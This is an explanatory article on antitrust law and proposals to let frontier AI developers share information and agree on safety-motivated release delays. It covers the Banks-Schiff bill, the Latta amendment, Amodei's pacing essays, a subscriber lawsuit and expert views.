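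Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but the government did not. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has since dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

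On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, and that this agreement could harm paying customers. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also reported that Altman, unlike Amodei, thought safety work did not have to wait for an antitrust waiver.

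### What each proposal would permit

Suppose OpenAI discovers that thousands of fake accounts are distilling its model, which means using its answers to train a copy. It sends Anthropic a list of the accounts' internet addresses. The two companies can still compete as before. Now suppose they agree that neither will release a new model before March. Their customers have to wait for better products, and neither company needs to fear losing them to the other in the meantime.

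The Banks-Schiff bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed risks, including distillation by China, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department's antitrust chief before starting a delay but would not need permission.

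Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and monopolisation, but in the text that prohibition applies only to the exchange of information. Companies that fixed prices under cover of a delay would probably still lose their protection, because safety must be the delay's "exclusive purpose" and at most an insubstantial part of it may serve other ends. But a delay can keep prices up without anyone mentioning prices, and the bill does not limit how long a delay may last. The notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn what the companies had agreed.

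If someone sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and their purpose. This is a real safeguard, though a company can easily have two motives for the same delay. The bill gives the government less power over companies that prove their purpose. A court could then stop the delay for probably increasing security risks overall, but apparently not for costing customers too much.

Latta's amendment was more cautious. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers exchanging information to coordinate a delay, but does not expressly mention agreements to delay. It requires notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could ask a court to stop companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

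| Proposal | What companies could do together | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Latta amendment, June | Exchange information about risks, including to coordinate a delay | Two agencies receive notice and can challenge unreasonable harm to competition |
| Banks-Schiff bill, July | Exchange information, and agree to delay or limit AI | The Justice Department receives notice and can challenge a false purpose or an increase in risk |
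| Amodei's essay, September | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress | Support for coordination that is now legally difficult |

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised on the bill, compares it to a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The comparison supports only half of the bill, because the 2015 law protects sharing and assistance, and an agreement to hold back products goes much further.

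The article gives specific reasons for allowing delays. If three American companies have similar models and only two restrict access, a Chinese developer can distil the third company's model. A company might also want to give the government more than the 30 days that a recent executive order suggests for reviewing a model before release, but it would fall behind if it did so alone. Both delays are short and have a definite end. A narrower exemption could cover such cases without letting companies agree on the pace of the whole industry.

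### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds are so likely to do harm that courts condemn them automatically, or per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement to limit output is a standard example. An agreement to pause model releases could look like one, whatever the reason for it.

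The suspicion is reasonable, since a delay for safety can affect customers the same way as a delay for profit. Suppose three developers agree to postpone their next models by six months. Without the agreement, new models would have forced down the price of the current ones, saving each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month. Over the six months, the subscribers together overpay by $300 million. American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss, so the companies could owe $900 million.

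Even an agreement that avoided automatic condemnation could be struck down, because courts may refuse to count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask judges to decide otherwise for their profession. AI developers could argue that the dangers of AI are far greater and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that argument in court.

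The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a type of model when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the developers carries the most risk. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

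The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Developers that don't trust each other much will want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement.

The subscribers who sued in September have the opposite difficulty, because they must show that an agreement existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the regional telephone companies descended from Bell had conspired not to compete, holding that similar behaviour was not enough. The AI companies have not even behaved as if they had agreed to stop, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both appeared within about two months of the lawsuit. The Court has also, since 1961, protected companies' right to campaign together for a law that would reduce competition. Still, when one chief executive proposes a slowdown and others publicly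 welcome it, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Much will depend on whether the executives were asking for a law or making promises to each other.

Even a weak lawsuit may discourage restraint. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within two weeks of this lawsuit. A company can lawfully make that decision alone, but its lawyers now have to consider how the decision will look alongside its chief executive's support for slowing down.

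### What companies may already do

Rivals can cooperate on safety in many ways that do not restrict their products. Examples in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) include joint testing, warning each other of incidents and pooling computing capacity for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing law allows more of this work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

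Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department would currently challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months and do not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Another statute reduces the legal risk for registered research ventures, but it suits formal projects better than an urgent call between engineers at different companies.

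General guidance would help with routine cases. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on how competitors may collaborate in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on replacements. According to Just Security, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. If that is typical, uncertainty about the law is blocking cooperation that probably wouldn't harm customers. But companies and their allies have a reason to stress this obstacle, and Just Security says rivalry may also limit how much the companies want to work together.

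A standards body could write common tests for dangerous models. Developers could then compete to pass those tests quickly, without agreeing on a release date. An open process and cheap access to testing would help keep the largest companies from using the standard against smaller rivals.

A law that requires developers to stop or slow down would best protect them from antitrust claims. Felstead notes that a company obeying such a law is plainly not conspiring with its competitors. Informal encouragement, such as a White House request for a slowdown, would protect companies much less. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not make the scheme lawful.

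### The case against trusting the companies

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven answers:

| Position | Answers |
|---|---|
| No exemption, because existing law is enough | 2 |
| No exemption, but agency guidance would help | 3 |
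| Guidance is needed, in preference to an exemption | 1 |
| An exemption or guidance is needed | 1 |

Six of the seven therefore oppose or prefer to avoid an exemption, and the Chamber describes most of its respondents as resisting one. One respondent points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another fears that if agencies accept safety as an excuse for harming competition, they will soon have to accept other social goals too. Two doubt that Congress would write a good exemption, partly because technology could make it obsolete.

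One of the two experts who consider existing law sufficient also thinks major developers have shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe, and recommends regulating AI in advance. This combination of strict antitrust enforcement and firm-level regulation is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that anyone who takes AI risk seriously should want competition law relaxed.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still see a use for safety talks between rival companies, and propose a way to structure them as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

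Karpf likewise asks who should set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise is reassuring to companies that might sign up, but to an antitrust lawyer it sounds like an offer to preserve the leaders' positions.

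Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both agree to progress at half their usual speed, the leader's advantage grows to a year. If they agree instead on a ceiling that no model may exceed until it passes certain tests, the leader has to wait at the ceiling while its rival catches up. The "moat-digging" charge is therefore much stronger against a limit on speed than against a ceiling. A ceiling could still protect the whole group from newcomers if the tests were expensive.

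Ferguson's complaint that companies want both regulation and an exemption has some merit, because large developers could use the exemption to restrain one another while the rules kept smaller firms out. But a company may also want both for an innocent reason, if it expects Congress to take years to regulate and wants permission to coordinate in the meantime. Lawmakers could test that explanation by giving any exemption an early expiry date, which the Banks-Schiff bill lacks, and by publishing each agreement once doing so would not help an attacker.

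### Private agreements and public rules

Amodei moved closer to the public route in November. In September he had described companies coordinating with government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this step as democratic governments and industry working together. It proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had asked in June for the option of a temporary pause.

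A legal limit on how fast companies develop AI would resolve most of the conflict with antitrust law. Congress could, for example, adopt the common rule from Gan's model of racing, which caps the share of computing power that each developer uses to make models more capable. Developers would still compete on price, reliability and service, and none would need to discuss its plans with a rival.

Government regulation would also work better with structural reform than a private agreement would. Private agreements are easiest to make among a few developers, so breaking up companies would make them harder. Going from five companies to ten would raise the number of pairs of rivals that might distrust each other from ten to 45. A regulator would have more companies to inspect after a break-up, but it would not need them to trust one another. Relying on private agreements therefore gives governments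 a reason to tolerate concentration that they would not have if they set their own rules.

The public route requires a government that can write and enforce such a rule. Progress is hard to define in a statute, and much of it happens in models that only a company's staff can see. Embedded evaluators would help if they reported to someone other than the developer. Congress would also have to pass a law, which Felstead considered the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

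The federal government can already act quickly against one company's models. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. But stopping one company's models gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. A limit on the pace of AI development has to bind all the companies equally, which requires published criteria and officials who can measure progress inside several companies at once.

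An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. Just Security attributes part of their progress to distilling American models, so slower American releases might slow them too. If they can advance without distillation, a longer American slowdown would let them catch up, and the United States would need the agreement with China that Amodei left for his third step.
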